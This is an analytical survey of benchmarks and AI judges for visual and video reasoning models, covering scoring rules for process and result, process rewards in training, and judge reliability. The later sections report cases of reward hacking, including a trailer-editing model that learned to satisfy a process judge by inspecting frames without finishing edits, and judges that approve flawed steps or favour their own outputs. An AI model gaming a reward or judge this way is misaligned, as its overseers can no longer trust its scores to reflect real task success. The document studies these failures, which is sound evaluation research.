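The benchmark VBVR-Bench avoids judge noise by scoring the path with fixed rules. Its tasks have unique solutions that a single still image can't convey. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling* that people scored 0.974 out of 1, Sora 2 0.546 and Veo 3.1 0.480. Sora 2 also ranks above Veo 3.1 in VIPER, and the human score shows that flawed tasks don't explain the models' low scores. But these overall scores can't show how many correct endings had an invalid path.

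### Static and dynamic questions in WorldReasonBench

VIPER gives each video a single verdict on its process. *WorldReasonBench* instead uses five to seven questions per video, so it can show which aspects of a scene a model gets wrong. Its 436 cases each have a starting picture and an instruction, and they cover world knowledge, human behaviour, logic, and information such as text and data. A vision-language model answers the questions from frames sampled four times a second, and a language model compares its answers with reference answers.

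The questions fall into four types. The examples below are invented, for a video in which an apple drops from a branch.

| Type | Share of questions | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 28.4% | State (static) | Is the apple on the ground at the end? |
| Detail | 24.7% | Fidelity (static) | Is the apple still the same colour? |
| Temporal | 19.7% | Process (dynamic) | Does the stem break before the apple falls? |
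| Reasoning | 27.1% | Mechanism (dynamic) | Does the apple speed up as it falls? |

The benchmark's reasoning gap is the static score minus the dynamic score, and each of these averages two types of question:

Static score = (state + fidelity) / 2

Dynamic score = (process + mechanism) / 2

A large positive gap, which the benchmark treats as a sign of outcome-hacking, can also arise when a video never reaches the right ending. Factual questions can concern the initial state as well as the final one, and the model receives the initial state as a picture. A video in which the apple never moves could therefore be correct on some static questions and fail the dynamic ones.

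The main score combines overall accuracy with the dynamic score:

Score = accuracy^0.8 × dynamic score^0.2

The dynamic score has a small exponent, so the penalty for a poor process is fairly mild. Suppose one model scores 80 on static questions and 20 on dynamic ones. With the question shares in the table, its accuracy is about 52 and its main score is about 43. A second model that scores 43 on every type of question gets the same main score, though its dynamic score is more than twice as high.

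ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had the highest main score of the 11 models, at 39.8. Veo 3.1 Fast scored 35.3, Sora 2 34.3, Kling 32.7 and Wan 2.6 32.4. The six open models scored between 14.4 and 17.9, and their failures were concentrated in the dynamic questions, according to the benchmark's analysis.

Sora 2's accuracy was 35.1% without hints. If this figure and its main score of 34.3 come from the same questions, its dynamic score must have been about 31 and its static score about 38, a gap of roughly seven points. Sora 2 was therefore weak on both types of question, and good endings with bad processes can't explain most of its errors. This doesn't conflict with VIPER's 50%, because that figure covers only the videos that reached the goal, while the gap is an average over all videos.

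A model can get a high rating for overall quality but a low score on the questions about events. In the human behaviour category, Kling had the highest quality rating of all 11 models (87.2) but the lowest main score of the five proprietary models (32.5). Sora 2 had the highest main score (44.7), with a quality rating of 76.7. Temporal consistency and visual appeal make up 60% of the quality rating, so an attractive video can rate well even if the wrong thing happens in it.

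### Text hints and inconsistent frames in MME-CoF-Pro

*WorldReasonBench* also tests whether prompts that describe the expected changes help. These hints raised Sora 2's accuracy by 10.3 points and the open models' accuracy by 9.9 to 14.8 points. In *MME-CoF-Pro*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such gains come with a better process.

Their benchmark has 303 samples in 16 categories, from counting objects to robot tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of necessary steps for each sample, and people corrected the list in three rounds. The Reasoning Score is the share of these steps that appear correctly in the video:

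Reasoning Score = correctly completed steps / all required steps

Gemini 2.5 Flash makes the judgments from every tenth frame (2.4 frames per second). A separate Consistency Score measures whether content stays coherent across frames without abrupt changes. Veo 3.1 had the highest average Reasoning Score of seven models, at 56%, followed by Sora 2 at 50%.

Each model also received the same prompts with a text hint describing the key steps. The table shows the hint's effect on questions about visual details, where a video typically has to zoom in on the right part of a picture. Figures are percentages, first without the hint and then with it.

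| Model | Reasoning Score | Consistency Score |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 61.5 → 80.1 | 51.2 → 51.2 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 65.7 → 71.7 | 47.6 → 45.8 |
| Sora 2 | 40.3 → 68.1 | 22.8 → 36.1 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 19.8 → 49.1 | 50.0 → 57.6 |
| Seedance 1.0 Fast | 26.1 → 37.8 | 55.6 → 42.3 |
| Kling 2.1 | 2.0 → 0.0 | 64.7 → 48.1 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 30.2 → 38.3 | 36.1 → 25.5 |

Six of the seven models completed more steps with the hint. Consistency fell for three of these six, rose for two and stayed the same for Veo 3.1. Even after its large improvement, Sora 2 had a Consistency Score of only 36.1%. So a video can show more of the required events while its content still changes abruptly between frames.

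Qi and colleagues conclude that text hints improve apparent correctness but often cause inconsistency and hallucinated reasoning. The claim about apparent correctness is well supported. The hint describes key steps that the judge then checks for, so a model can gain points by drawing those steps without having worked them out.

The link between hints and inconsistency is less clear. Across visual details, robot tasks and counting, hints raised a model's Reasoning Score in 13 cases and lowered it in eight. Consistency fell in eight of the cases where the score rose and in four of those where it fell. Hints therefore seem to make some videos less consistent whether or not they help the model complete more steps. Zooming can also lower consistency if the model cuts abruptly to a close-up, even when the close-up shows the right detail.

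High consistency isn't evidence of a good process either, because a video that hardly changes can be perfectly consistent without completing the task. Without hints, Kling 2.1 had the highest Consistency Score on visual details but completed only 2% of the steps. Its results on counting were similar, with 75.3% for consistency and 11.8% for steps.

Qi and colleagues also tried visual hints for eight of the categories, drawing boxes or arrows on the starting picture. The hints helped more with structured, spatial tasks than with fine details. Some models treated the marks as part of the scene and included them in the action, which created a new process error.

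In a small human check of the Reasoning Score, ten people rated ten videos, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the automatic scores. This suggests that the score measures something relevant, but it is not enough to show whether small differences between models are real.

### Results for newer models

The newest comparison, *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026), tested nine video models, including Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and MiniMax-H3, on 27 tasks such as solving mazes and untying knots. The researchers used half of the benchmark's 810 instances to save money.

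The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, first checks the video at four frames per second, in overlapping windows of ten frames, and flags suspicious intervals. It then checks those intervals at eight frames per second. This should catch brief violations that VIPER's default rate would miss, without giving the judge one very long series of images.

The score is completeness, which measures progress towards the goal, multiplied by a rubric score for the process. A video that breaks a rule x times gets 1/(x + 1) for that rule, and the rubric score is the average over all the rules. The table shows results out of 100, overall and for two of the four domains.

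| Model | Structured puzzles | Physical manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 44.6 | 56.0 | 51.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 50.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Kling 3.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Sora 2 | 29.5 | 40.8 | 36.7 |
| Gen 4.5 | 22.9 | 45.0 | 36.6 |
| Wan 2.7 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 35.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 22.4 | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 10.4 | 24.4 | 21.6 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

Newer models have improved. On VIPER, Seedance 1.5 had less than half the POC of Veo 3.1 or Sora 2, but on VGI-Bench its successor, Seedance 2.0, beats both by more than 14 points. Wan 2.7 also scores 14 points higher than Wan 2.2. But Seedance 2.0 still drops from 54.6 on easy tasks about changes over time to 33.4 on hard ones.

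A score of 51.0 doesn't mean Seedance 2.0 solved 51% of the tasks by a valid process. Suppose a video reaches the goal of a task with five rules but breaks one rule once. Its rubric score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, so it gets 90% of the points if the judge rates it complete. Even with ten violations of that rule, it would get about 82%. Its POC score would be zero if the judge saw any violation. He and colleagues also calculate a strict success rate, which counts only videos with perfect completeness and process scores. That rate is closer to POC, but it doesn't show how many unsuccessful videos reached the right ending.

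The choice of tasks also affects the scores. He and colleagues accepted a task only if at least one of several leading models could solve a sample of it and at least one other failed. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing models, but it excludes tasks that all or none of the models could solve.

The starting pictures in VGI-Bench look like photographs, whereas many of VIPER's puzzles are simple computer-drawn diagrams. In controlled comparisons, He and colleagues found that abstract pictures more often led models to ignore constraints or produce a collapsed scene. Some of the invalid processes in VIPER may therefore reflect trouble with an unfamiliar picture style rather than with the puzzle. Using POC to score the same maze as a line drawing and as a photograph of a garden would help to separate the effect of picture style from the difficulty of the puzzle.

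## How should missing stages be scored and stage scores combined?

It makes sense to deduct points for a missing stage only if the task asks for that stage. No single rule for combining stage scores suits every purpose, so benchmarks should publish the process and result scores for each task alongside any combined score. The rules for scoring missing stages and combining scores can change which model ranks first, even when the judgments of each response stay the same.

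### Ways to skip a step

Some systems show no intermediate steps. On GGBench, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image output only a finished drawing, so a grader cannot tell whether their process was good or bad.

A model can also stop a sequence too early. *InterleaveThinker* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a unified model that draws a repeated movement, such as a push-up, may stop at an intermediate state that looks like the goal. Someone who has done one push-up is in the same position as someone who has done three, so if the prompt asks for three and the model stops after one, the last image still matches the reference. Outcome-only scoring would miss the error, and a grader would have to count the repetitions to find it.

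Zheng and colleagues attribute this to "visual over-reliance", meaning that the latest image influences the model so strongly that it loses track of the overall task. In their system, a planner therefore writes every instruction before any image is generated. An image generator then carries out the instructions one at a time, and a critic checks each image and can rewrite the prompt for another attempt. On UEval, a benchmark of illustrated answers, this system scored 66.3, compared with 54.5 when a single model both checked the last image and planned the next step. The difference fits their explanation, but the single model also had to learn two jobs, and the scores don't show how often either version stopped early. Giving a model the images isn't always harmful, since GPT-6 Astra received each one in WorldCast and still improved Nano Banana Pro's results.

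Finally, a model can skip necessary states and continue. In the pentagon construction, it might go straight from image 1 to image 4, so its response contains only images 1, 4 and 5 of the reference. The score depends on how the grader matches the images. If the grader looks for each required state anywhere in the response, it finds three of the five, or 60%. If it compares images by position, image 4 is checked against image 2 and image 5 against image 3, so only image 1 matches and the score is 20%.

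Step accuracy also depends on the denominator. Suppose a model draws six correct images for an eight-move maze and stops. Its step accuracy is 75% if the grader divides by the number of required moves, as in Uni-MMMU, but 100% if the grader divides by the number of images drawn.

### When skipping a step is a fault

Leaving out a step in a straightedge-and-compass problem is a fault, because the steps are part of the answer. But solving a maze without showing the intermediate positions is a sign of competence when the task asks only for a route, because anyone can check the route from the final drawing. The image editor that Han and colleagues trained solved 97% of its mazes in a single image.

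Many tasks require reasoning without specifying how much. One problem in CRYSTAL involves comparing the shaded parts of three equal squares. Qwen3-VL-32B calculated that each shaded part was a quarter of its square and correctly concluded that all three were equal. All six of its steps matched the reference, but the reference has 31 steps, so its recall was 0.19 and its Match F1 was 0.32.

Barrios and Jin describe this response as cherry-picking because it leaves out the midpoints, the diagonals and the proofs that certain triangles are congruent. But three correct areas are enough to answer a question about three areas, since CRYSTAL's prompt doesn't require a proof of each one.

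For tasks that do ask for the process, a good test is whether someone could carry out each step using only what came before. A model that marks M and Q in the same image has combined two steps without leaving anything out. But if it uses the length AQ without ever finding Q, the reader can't reproduce the construction.

When a response shows no steps, a grader can't tell whether the process behind it was valid. Scoring the missing process as zero makes the response look the same as one with a bad process, whereas a separate "not shown" verdict keeps the two cases distinct.

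### How the rule for missing stages changes a ranking

Wei and colleagues leave the process score blank for systems that output only a final drawing, and use the result score as the overall score. The table compares this rule with two alternatives for GGBench's direct image generators: scoring the missing process as 0, or as 20, apparently the value of the lowest rating on GGBench's scale. GPT-image-1's result score comes from the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

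| Model | Process | Result | Overall, published rule | Overall, missing process = 0 | Overall, missing process = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1 | – | 39.11 | 39.1 | 19.6 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana | 44.83 | 22.81 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Seedream 4.0 | – | 24.45 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-Image | – | 22.75 | 22.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| BAGEL | 21.84 | 19.99 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Janus | 21.69 | 19.76 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

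Under the published rule, Seedream 4.0 scores 24.45, ahead of BAGEL at 20.91. If the missing process counts as zero, Seedream drops to 12.2, below BAGEL. GPT-image-1 falls from first place to fourth, behind Janus, even though its result score is almost twice Janus's. If the missing process counts as 20 points, Seedream is ahead of BAGEL again, but GPT-image-1 is still behind Nano Banana.

The 20-point rule is closest to GGBench's written rubric, which caps process consistency at 1 out of 5 for a response with only one figure. The rubric doesn't cap step accuracy, so a good single drawing might score slightly more than 20. Wei and colleagues evidently didn't apply the process consistency cap to Seedream and Qwen-Image.

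Scoring Seedream's missing intermediate stage as zero would be hard to justify in a comparison with BAGEL. Seedream's final drawings scored higher than BAGEL's, and human experts also rated its responses higher, at 37.56 to 20.12. BAGEL can overtake it only if showing steps counts in BAGEL's favour. Showing steps should count on a construction problem, but BAGEL's process score of 21.84 is barely above the apparent minimum. If Seedream received a zero, BAGEL would win mainly because it drew some intermediate images, regardless of their quality.

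In Zheng and colleagues' results on UEval, a missing part does count as zero. The overall score is the mean of a text score and an image score. The image generator FLUX.2-klein writes no text, so it gets 0 for text, 36.4 for images and 18.2 overall. Under GGBench's rule it would get 36.4 overall and rank above BAGEL, which scored 31.0. The zero is easier to defend here because UEval's tasks ask for an illustrated explanation, and pictures without text are only part of one.

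When some systems can't show their process, the clearest solution is to publish two rankings, one for the final results of all systems and one for the processes of those that show them. A benchmark that needs a single number should fix its scoring rule before testing and include the expected steps in the models' instructions.

### Mean, product or both required

The rule for combining stage scores can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks, and a grader marks each process as valid or invalid and each result as right or wrong.

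| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a valid process | 30 | 50 |
| Tasks with a right result | 60 | 40 |
| Tasks with both | 20 | 35 |
| **Score by each rule (%)** | | |
| Result only | 60 | 40 |
| Mean of the two rates | 45 | 45 |
| Product of the two rates | 18 | 20 |
| Both required | 20 | 35 |

A scores higher on results alone, the two tie on the mean, and B scores much higher when a right result and a valid process are both required. Someone who needs an answer and can check it independently would do better with A, but a student who wants to follow the solution would do better with B, because 35 of B's 40 right results come with a valid process, compared with 20 of A's 60.

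The mean lets a good process make up for a wrong result, and vice versa. A model with a valid process on 90 tasks and no correct results would also score 45.

With a product, it matters whether the benchmark multiplies before or after averaging. If it multiplies the two verdicts on each task, counting each as 1 or 0, and then averages, the score is the share of tasks with both a valid process and a right result. If it multiplies the overall rates, A gets 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% and B gets 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%. This product equals the share of tasks with both only if a valid process is equally common among right and wrong results. For B, it is far more common among right results (35 of 40) than among wrong ones (15 of 60), so the product gives 20% when B gets both right on 35% of tasks.

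Requiring both a valid process and a correct result corresponds to process-outcome consistency in VIPER. Of these rules, it best measures complete success, but it gives no credit for the 15 tasks on which B had a valid process and a wrong result.

### What two averages leave open

If a benchmark publishes only the average for each stage, readers can't work out the share of tasks where a model got both the process and the result right (j). They can only calculate upper and lower limits on j from the share with a valid process (p) and the share with a right result (r).

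Every task with both has a valid process, so j can't be larger than p. For the same reason it can't be larger than r. The share of tasks with at least one of the two is p + r − j, because adding p and r counts the tasks with both twice. This share can't exceed 1, so j must be at least p + r − 1. It also can't be negative. Together, these conditions give

max(0, p + r − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, r)

For model A, j could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and for model B from 0 to 40%. The published averages would therefore fit A getting both right on 30 tasks and B on none, or B on 40 and A on none. The outcome-hacking rate, r − j, could be from 30% to 60% for A and from 0 to 40% for B.

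The limits are narrow only when a model does very well or very badly on at least one stage. If p and r are both 90%, j is between 80% and 90%. If both are 50%, j can be anywhere between 0% and 50%.

VIPER's results show that average stage scores don't determine how often a model succeeds at both stages. At one frame per second, Veo 3.1 reached the goal in 59.7% of its videos and had a valid process in 21.8%. From these figures alone, the share with both could be anywhere from 0 to 21.8%, and the measured share was 20.3%. For Sora 2, the possible range was 0 to 31.0% and the measured share was 23.3%. Sora 2 led by three points on the measured share, compared with a nine-point difference between the upper limits.

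These limits don't apply directly to GGBench because its averages are based on graded marks. Nano Banana's process score of 44.83 doesn't mean that 44.83% of its processes were valid. Readers would need the separate marks for each response and have to choose a pass mark for each stage.

Publishing a file with one row per task would solve most of these problems. Each row would contain the process mark, the result mark and a note of any missing stage. Readers could then apply whichever combining rule suits their purpose and check whether a ranking depends on the rule.

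### Rewarding steps during training

Developers also use stage scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the choice of rule affects what the model learns. Barrios and Jin trained two small models with a rule they call the Causal Process Reward:

- Right answer: reward = 0.65 + 0.35 × F1
- Wrong answer: reward = 0.3 × 0.35 × F1

Here F1 measures how well the model's steps match the reference steps, from 0 to 1. A right answer earns between 0.65 and 1, and a wrong one at most 0.105. Barrios and Jin call the reward multiplicative because the value of good steps depends on the answer. But a correct guess with no matching steps still earns 0.65, whereas it would earn 0 if the answer score were multiplied by F1.

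Training compares the model's attempts at the same problem. When all the attempts are right, each receives the same 0.65 for its answer, so their scores differ only by step match. When some are wrong, the answer matters most.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With the warm-up, the model first trains on format and answers alone. It then trains with the Causal Process Reward, starting with problems that have short reference solutions.

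| Training | Accuracy (%) | Match F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.85 | 0.480 | 0.898 | 0.347 |
| Answers only | 44.30 | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.308 |
| Sum of separate rewards | 44.92 | 0.426 | 0.983 | 0.284 |
| Causal Process Reward | 41.40 | 0.633 | 0.975 | 0.489 |
| Causal Process Reward after warm-up | 47.52 | 0.633 | 0.963 | 0.493 |

The Causal Process Reward improved the steps without the warm-up, but it raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, less than training on answers alone. With the warm-up, it also gave the best accuracy. Part of this advantage may come from more stable training, since the answers-only and summed-reward runs broke down by step 1,500, while the other two continued to step 2,800.

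In a separate validation test, raising the step weight from 0.35 to 0.80 and lowering the answer weight to 0.20 reduced accuracy from 82.7% to 74.8%. Match F1 fell only slightly, from 0.728 to 0.721.

### Rewarding intermediate images

The training method in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, called BRAID, rewards each generated image separately. GPT-5.2 scores every intermediate image on four criteria:

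- **Visual correctness:** whether the image carries out the intended operation.
- **Visual fidelity:** whether it is coherent and free of invented content.
- **Reasoning utility:** whether it provides useful evidence for the answer.
- **Trustworthiness:** whether it is unlikely to mislead someone reasoning from it.

BRAID takes an image's score on each of four criteria, subtracts the average score for all images in the model's attempts at the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation. This puts the criteria on a common scale. If an image scores 4 for correctness when the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, it gets +2 on that criterion. BRAID adds up the four values, multiplies the total by a weight and adds the result to the reward for the final answer. The text steps receive only the reward for the final answer. MoTiF, the method for reducing modal isolation, instead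 rewards a drawing for agreeing with a reference image.

BRAID starts from BAGEL, which averaged 59.46 on seven benchmarks of spatial reasoning and visual perception. Imitating worked solutions raised the average to 61.99. Reinforcement learning with only the final-answer reward raised it to 62.68, and adding the image reward raised it to 65.19. On VStar, which tests small visual details, the image reward added 4.48 points.

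Zheng and colleagues reward their critic partly for improving images. When it rewrites a prompt, its reward includes the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the new and old images (new minus old). A separate part rewards the critic for correctly judging whether an image is acceptable. Reinforcement learning with both parts raised the UEval image score from 70.4 to 74.0 and left the text score at 58.6.

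They argue that success at every step guarantees success for the whole sequence, but this is true only if the plan is correct. If the plan is wrong, the critic could approve every image and the final result would still be wrong.

### Better reasoning or a satisfied judge?

BRAID's gain can't come only from scoring well with GPT-5.2, because the seven benchmarks score final answers. The image reward therefore seems to have made the model more accurate, but it's less clear whether better images were the reason. They evidently weren't necessary in one published visual search problem, where the versions without the image reward or without image training answered correctly, as the full model did, even though only the full model drew faithful images.

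The evidence from CRYSTAL is weaker because the reward and the main measure of progress are so similar. InternVL3.5-4B, the other model Barrios and Jin trained, improved its Match F1 from 0.432 to 0.833 and its accuracy from 37.6% to 45.8%. Its average number of steps also rose, from 3.75 to 9.49. These averages are 0.32 and 0.82 of the reference average of 11.6 steps, almost the same as the model's recall before and after training (0.325 and 0.811). Its precision stayed at about 0.90. Most of the gain in Match F1 therefore came from writing more steps of the kind found in the references. Some of these steps may have helped, since accuracy also rose, but the model may already have been able to write them before training.

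The training reward also doesn't measure whether a step is correct. To save time, it compares steps by shared words instead of using the sentence encoder from the evaluation, so a step with the right words and a wrong number can still match. In one problem, a circle fits inside a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B calculated the sides as 10 and 20 and the area as 200. After training, it named the right operations but left out the calculations and answered 100. Other examples improved after training. On a question about shapes, InternVL3.5-4B went from 5 steps and a wrong answer to 17 steps that checked every option and led to the right answer.

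*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that automated rewards must use little compute, so they tend to score what is easy to verify, such as keywords or format. A stronger judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model often labeled an assembly task successful before it was complete. The agent's reward rose during training, but it never learned to complete the task.

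The clearest example of a process reward going wrong comes from video editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers using software tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each action, while fixed checks and a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the result. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on 81 new tasks. "Fine Cut" is the longest type of task, in which the model adds sound and transitions.

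| Training | Overall result | Fine Cut result | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Result reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| With a constant process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1 |
| With a process reward that fades to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2 |

With a constant process reward, the model learned to inspect more frames and write longer reasoning, which the process judge rewarded. Its process reward kept rising, but its result reward fell after the 30th of 50 training updates. The model often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of its allowance, without delivering an edit.

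The process reward was still useful early in training. When Zhao and colleagues reduced its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, the model achieved the best overall score and kept much of its footage-inspection behavior. The benefit was largest on Fine Cut, where a run contains many good and bad actions and a single score for the result does little to distinguish them.

This fits with *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that lists checking intermediate steps among the remedies for reward hacking. One method it describes gives the judge full reference solutions, which should make it harder to pass off an orderly but wrong process as a good one. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also track the final result with a separate judge and reduce the process reward if the two scores begin to diverge. Zhao and colleagues chose their schedule after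 seeing when the constant reward began to fail, so other tasks may need a different one.

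## How reliable are the AI judges that score the stages?

VLM judges can separate strong models from weak ones, but they often misjudge individual responses and rank models of similar quality poorly. Most published checks compare a judge's average scores or broad ratings with those of human experts. There is less evidence on whether judges can find one wrong step in a series of generated images.

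A process is harder to judge than a final result. For the pentagon, the judge has to read five images instead of one, and a slightly misplaced intersection in image 3 may be hard to see but still ruin the construction. The judge also has to recognize valid alternatives, such as bisecting the angle OMA. If a model picks the wrong Q and then carries out every later step correctly, it isn't obvious whether images 4 and 5 should count as wrong. WorldCast's judge has to ignore errors in other steps, while GGBench's rubric gives 2 out of 5 for consistency if the construction continues on an incorrect structure. Parsers like those in Uni-MMMU avoid most of these problems, but only on simple puzzles.

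### Gemini 2.5 Pro against three experts

Han and colleagues tested ViGoR-Bench's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a random sample of 1,080 final results and 540 process sequences. The sample contained 4,272 result scores and 1,064 process scores. Three experts scored the outputs using the judge's instructions, and the researchers treated the experts' average as the correct score. Gemini scored everything three times with reference answers and three times without.

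Result scores are pass or fail. Han and colleagues grouped the process scores into three bands: bad (0–33), moderate (34–67) and good (68–100). They counted the judge as agreeing with the experts if its score fell in the same band as theirs.

| | Agreement without references | Agreement with references | Variance between experts | Variance between Gemini's runs, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
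| Process | 68.0% | 73.3% | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| Result | 70.5% | 78.6% | 0.011 | 0.029 |

Agreement is five points lower on the process than on results, but this is weak evidence that Gemini judges processes worse, because chance agreement is also lower on the process. If all categories were equally common, random scoring would agree a third of the time on the three process bands and half the time on pass or fail results. Gemini would then have covered about 60% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement on the process and 57% on results. This comparison is rough because the categories are probably not equally common. The bands also hide large differences, since scores of 35 and 67 count as agreement.

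The experts varied more on the process than on results. Han and colleagues conclude that Gemini is about as consistent as the experts, but this holds only for the process. The variances imply that the experts split on roughly 3–5% of results, while Gemini gave conflicting verdicts on roughly 9–13%, because three pass-or-fail verdicts that split two to one have a variance of 2/9 or 1/3, depending on the formula.

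References raised agreement by 8.1 points on results and 5.3 on the process. The process gain is probably smaller because ViGoR-Bench's references describe the solved state, not the steps leading to it. Judges often have no reference for the process. GGBench's judge has none, and *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* also uses a judge without one to reward images during training. If that judge repeatedly misses a fault, the model can learn to make images with that fault.

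The agreement figures pool all four properties that ViGoR-Bench scores, including visual quality, so they don't show how well Gemini judges reasoning. Gemini's errors must also be unevenly spread. If it wrongly passed a fifth of all failed solutions, every model would have a reasoning success rate of about 20% or more, but Kling 1.6 scored 1.6%. Gemini must therefore recognize most clear failures and make most of its errors in other cases or on other properties.

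### What GGBench's correlation measures

Wei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9295 between GGBench's overall score and human ratings, and conclude that their automatic evaluation is highly reliable. For the human ratings, two experts rated each of 100 responses per model from 1 to 5, and a third stepped in if their ratings differed by more than one point.

| Model | Judge's overall score | Human rating | Difference |
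|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.08 | 83.06 | 25.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.11 | 72.12 | 18.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.77 | 68.12 | 18.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.45 | 49.55 | 8.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.74 | 66.77 | 30.03 |
| Nano Banana | 33.82 | 45.75 | 11.93 |
| GPT-4 | 33.04 | 55.99 | 22.95 |
| Janus | 20.73 | 19.46 | −1.27 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever the line's height or slope. If people always gave exactly twice the judge's score, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Across all 15 models in GGBench, the best-fitting line is

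Human rating ≈ 1.39 × judge's score + 1.1

This line predicts a human rating of about 80 for GPT-5, close to the actual 83.06. The judge and the experts both rank GPT-5 first, but their scores suggest very different levels of quality. Part of the gap arises because the experts rated the written steps and the drawing together, while the judge's overall score covers only the images.

The 15 pairs of model averages give a correlation of exactly 0.9295, so Wei and colleagues computed it over models, not over single responses. Averaging cancels out random errors. If the judge's score for each response were typically 30 points too high or too low, at random, its average over 1,411 responses would typically be off by less than one point. A judge could therefore rank models almost perfectly and still be of little use for deciding whether a particular construction is valid.

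The wide range of models also raises the correlation. Among the six models that the judge scored between 26 and 42, the correlation is only about 0.58. The judge ranks DeepSeek-R1 fourth, but the experts rank it sixth, below Qwen3-VL and GPT-4.

The published figure doesn't validate the stages separately, but the same table allows a partial check. For the 13 models with both scores, the human ratings correlate at about 0.94 with the process score and 0.75 with the result score. The result score apparently gives failed programs zero points and irrelevant drawings 20, which would weaken its correlation with any sensible rating, so the gap doesn't show that the judge assesses intermediate images better than final ones.

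*WorldReasonBench* found a rank correlation of 0.955 between its main score and human preferences across 11 video systems. Agreement was weaker for single videos. When judge models rated videos one at a time, the rank correlation with human ratings was only about 0.57 to 0.66. In direct comparisons, a judge picked the same video as the experts 89.1% of the time when the experts' ratings of the two videos differed by more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale, but only 47.5% of the time when they differed by 0.5 or less.

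### Can judges find the wrong step?

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test of judge reliability, VisualProcessBench, which contains 2,866 problems with images. AI models wrote the solutions, and people labelled 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. The steps are text, so the benchmark tests whether a judge can check reasoning about a given image, not whether it can check a generated image.

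The main measure is macro F1, the average of a judge's F1 score for recognizing correct steps and its F1 score for recognizing wrong ones. This prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. About 68% of the non-neutral steps are correct, so a judge that approved all of them would score 81 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, for an average of about 41.

GPT-4o, which GGBench uses as its judge, scored 60.3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62.3. Guessing would score about 50. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, scored 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on wrong ones because it approved nearly every step. A judge that does this would miss most outcome-hacking.

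*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) reported a score of 67.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in ViGoR-Bench. A judge that correctly labelled 70% of the right steps and 70% of the wrong ones would score about 68. Such a judge would mislabel about three steps in a typical nine-step solution. The new result suggests some progress since early 2025, but the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 57.9 in the earlier paper and 53.6 in this one.

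Human labels also contain errors. *TIM-PRM* (2025) examined 50 cases in which VisualPRM, the step-scoring model that Wang, Gao and colleagues trained, disagreed with the labels. Some of the labels were wrong. In other cases, VisualPRM gave low scores to valid opening steps, or to a valid last step that reached the right answer.

*VisualPRM* and many similar models learn from estimates of how often a solver reaches the right answer from a given step. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* that this can make scores too high. They trained a scorer on data from one solver and tested it with a weaker one. The scorer overestimated the weaker solver's chances of finishing correctly, especially on unfamiliar problems. Such a score is therefore partly a prediction about the solver and may not show whether the step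 itself is valid.

A stricter test of judges for stage-wise evaluation uses flawed solutions with correct answers. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) starts with easy visual questions that several models answer correctly. It then adds errors, such as a misread image or an invalid deduction, to a sound solution without changing the answer. The judge has to prefer the original solution and can't use the final answer to choose, since it is the same in both.

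There is little direct evidence on how reliably AI judges score generated intermediate images. ViGoR-Bench's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest, but its process scores cover whole sequences, so agreement with the experts doesn't show whether the judge identified which image was wrong.

### Judges from the same family

A judge may favour its own responses or those of related models. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 photographs and rate one another's captions. After adjusting for how high each judge's ratings tended to be and how highly the judges as a group rated each model's captions, they found that all 12 judges favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other models in the LLaVA family.

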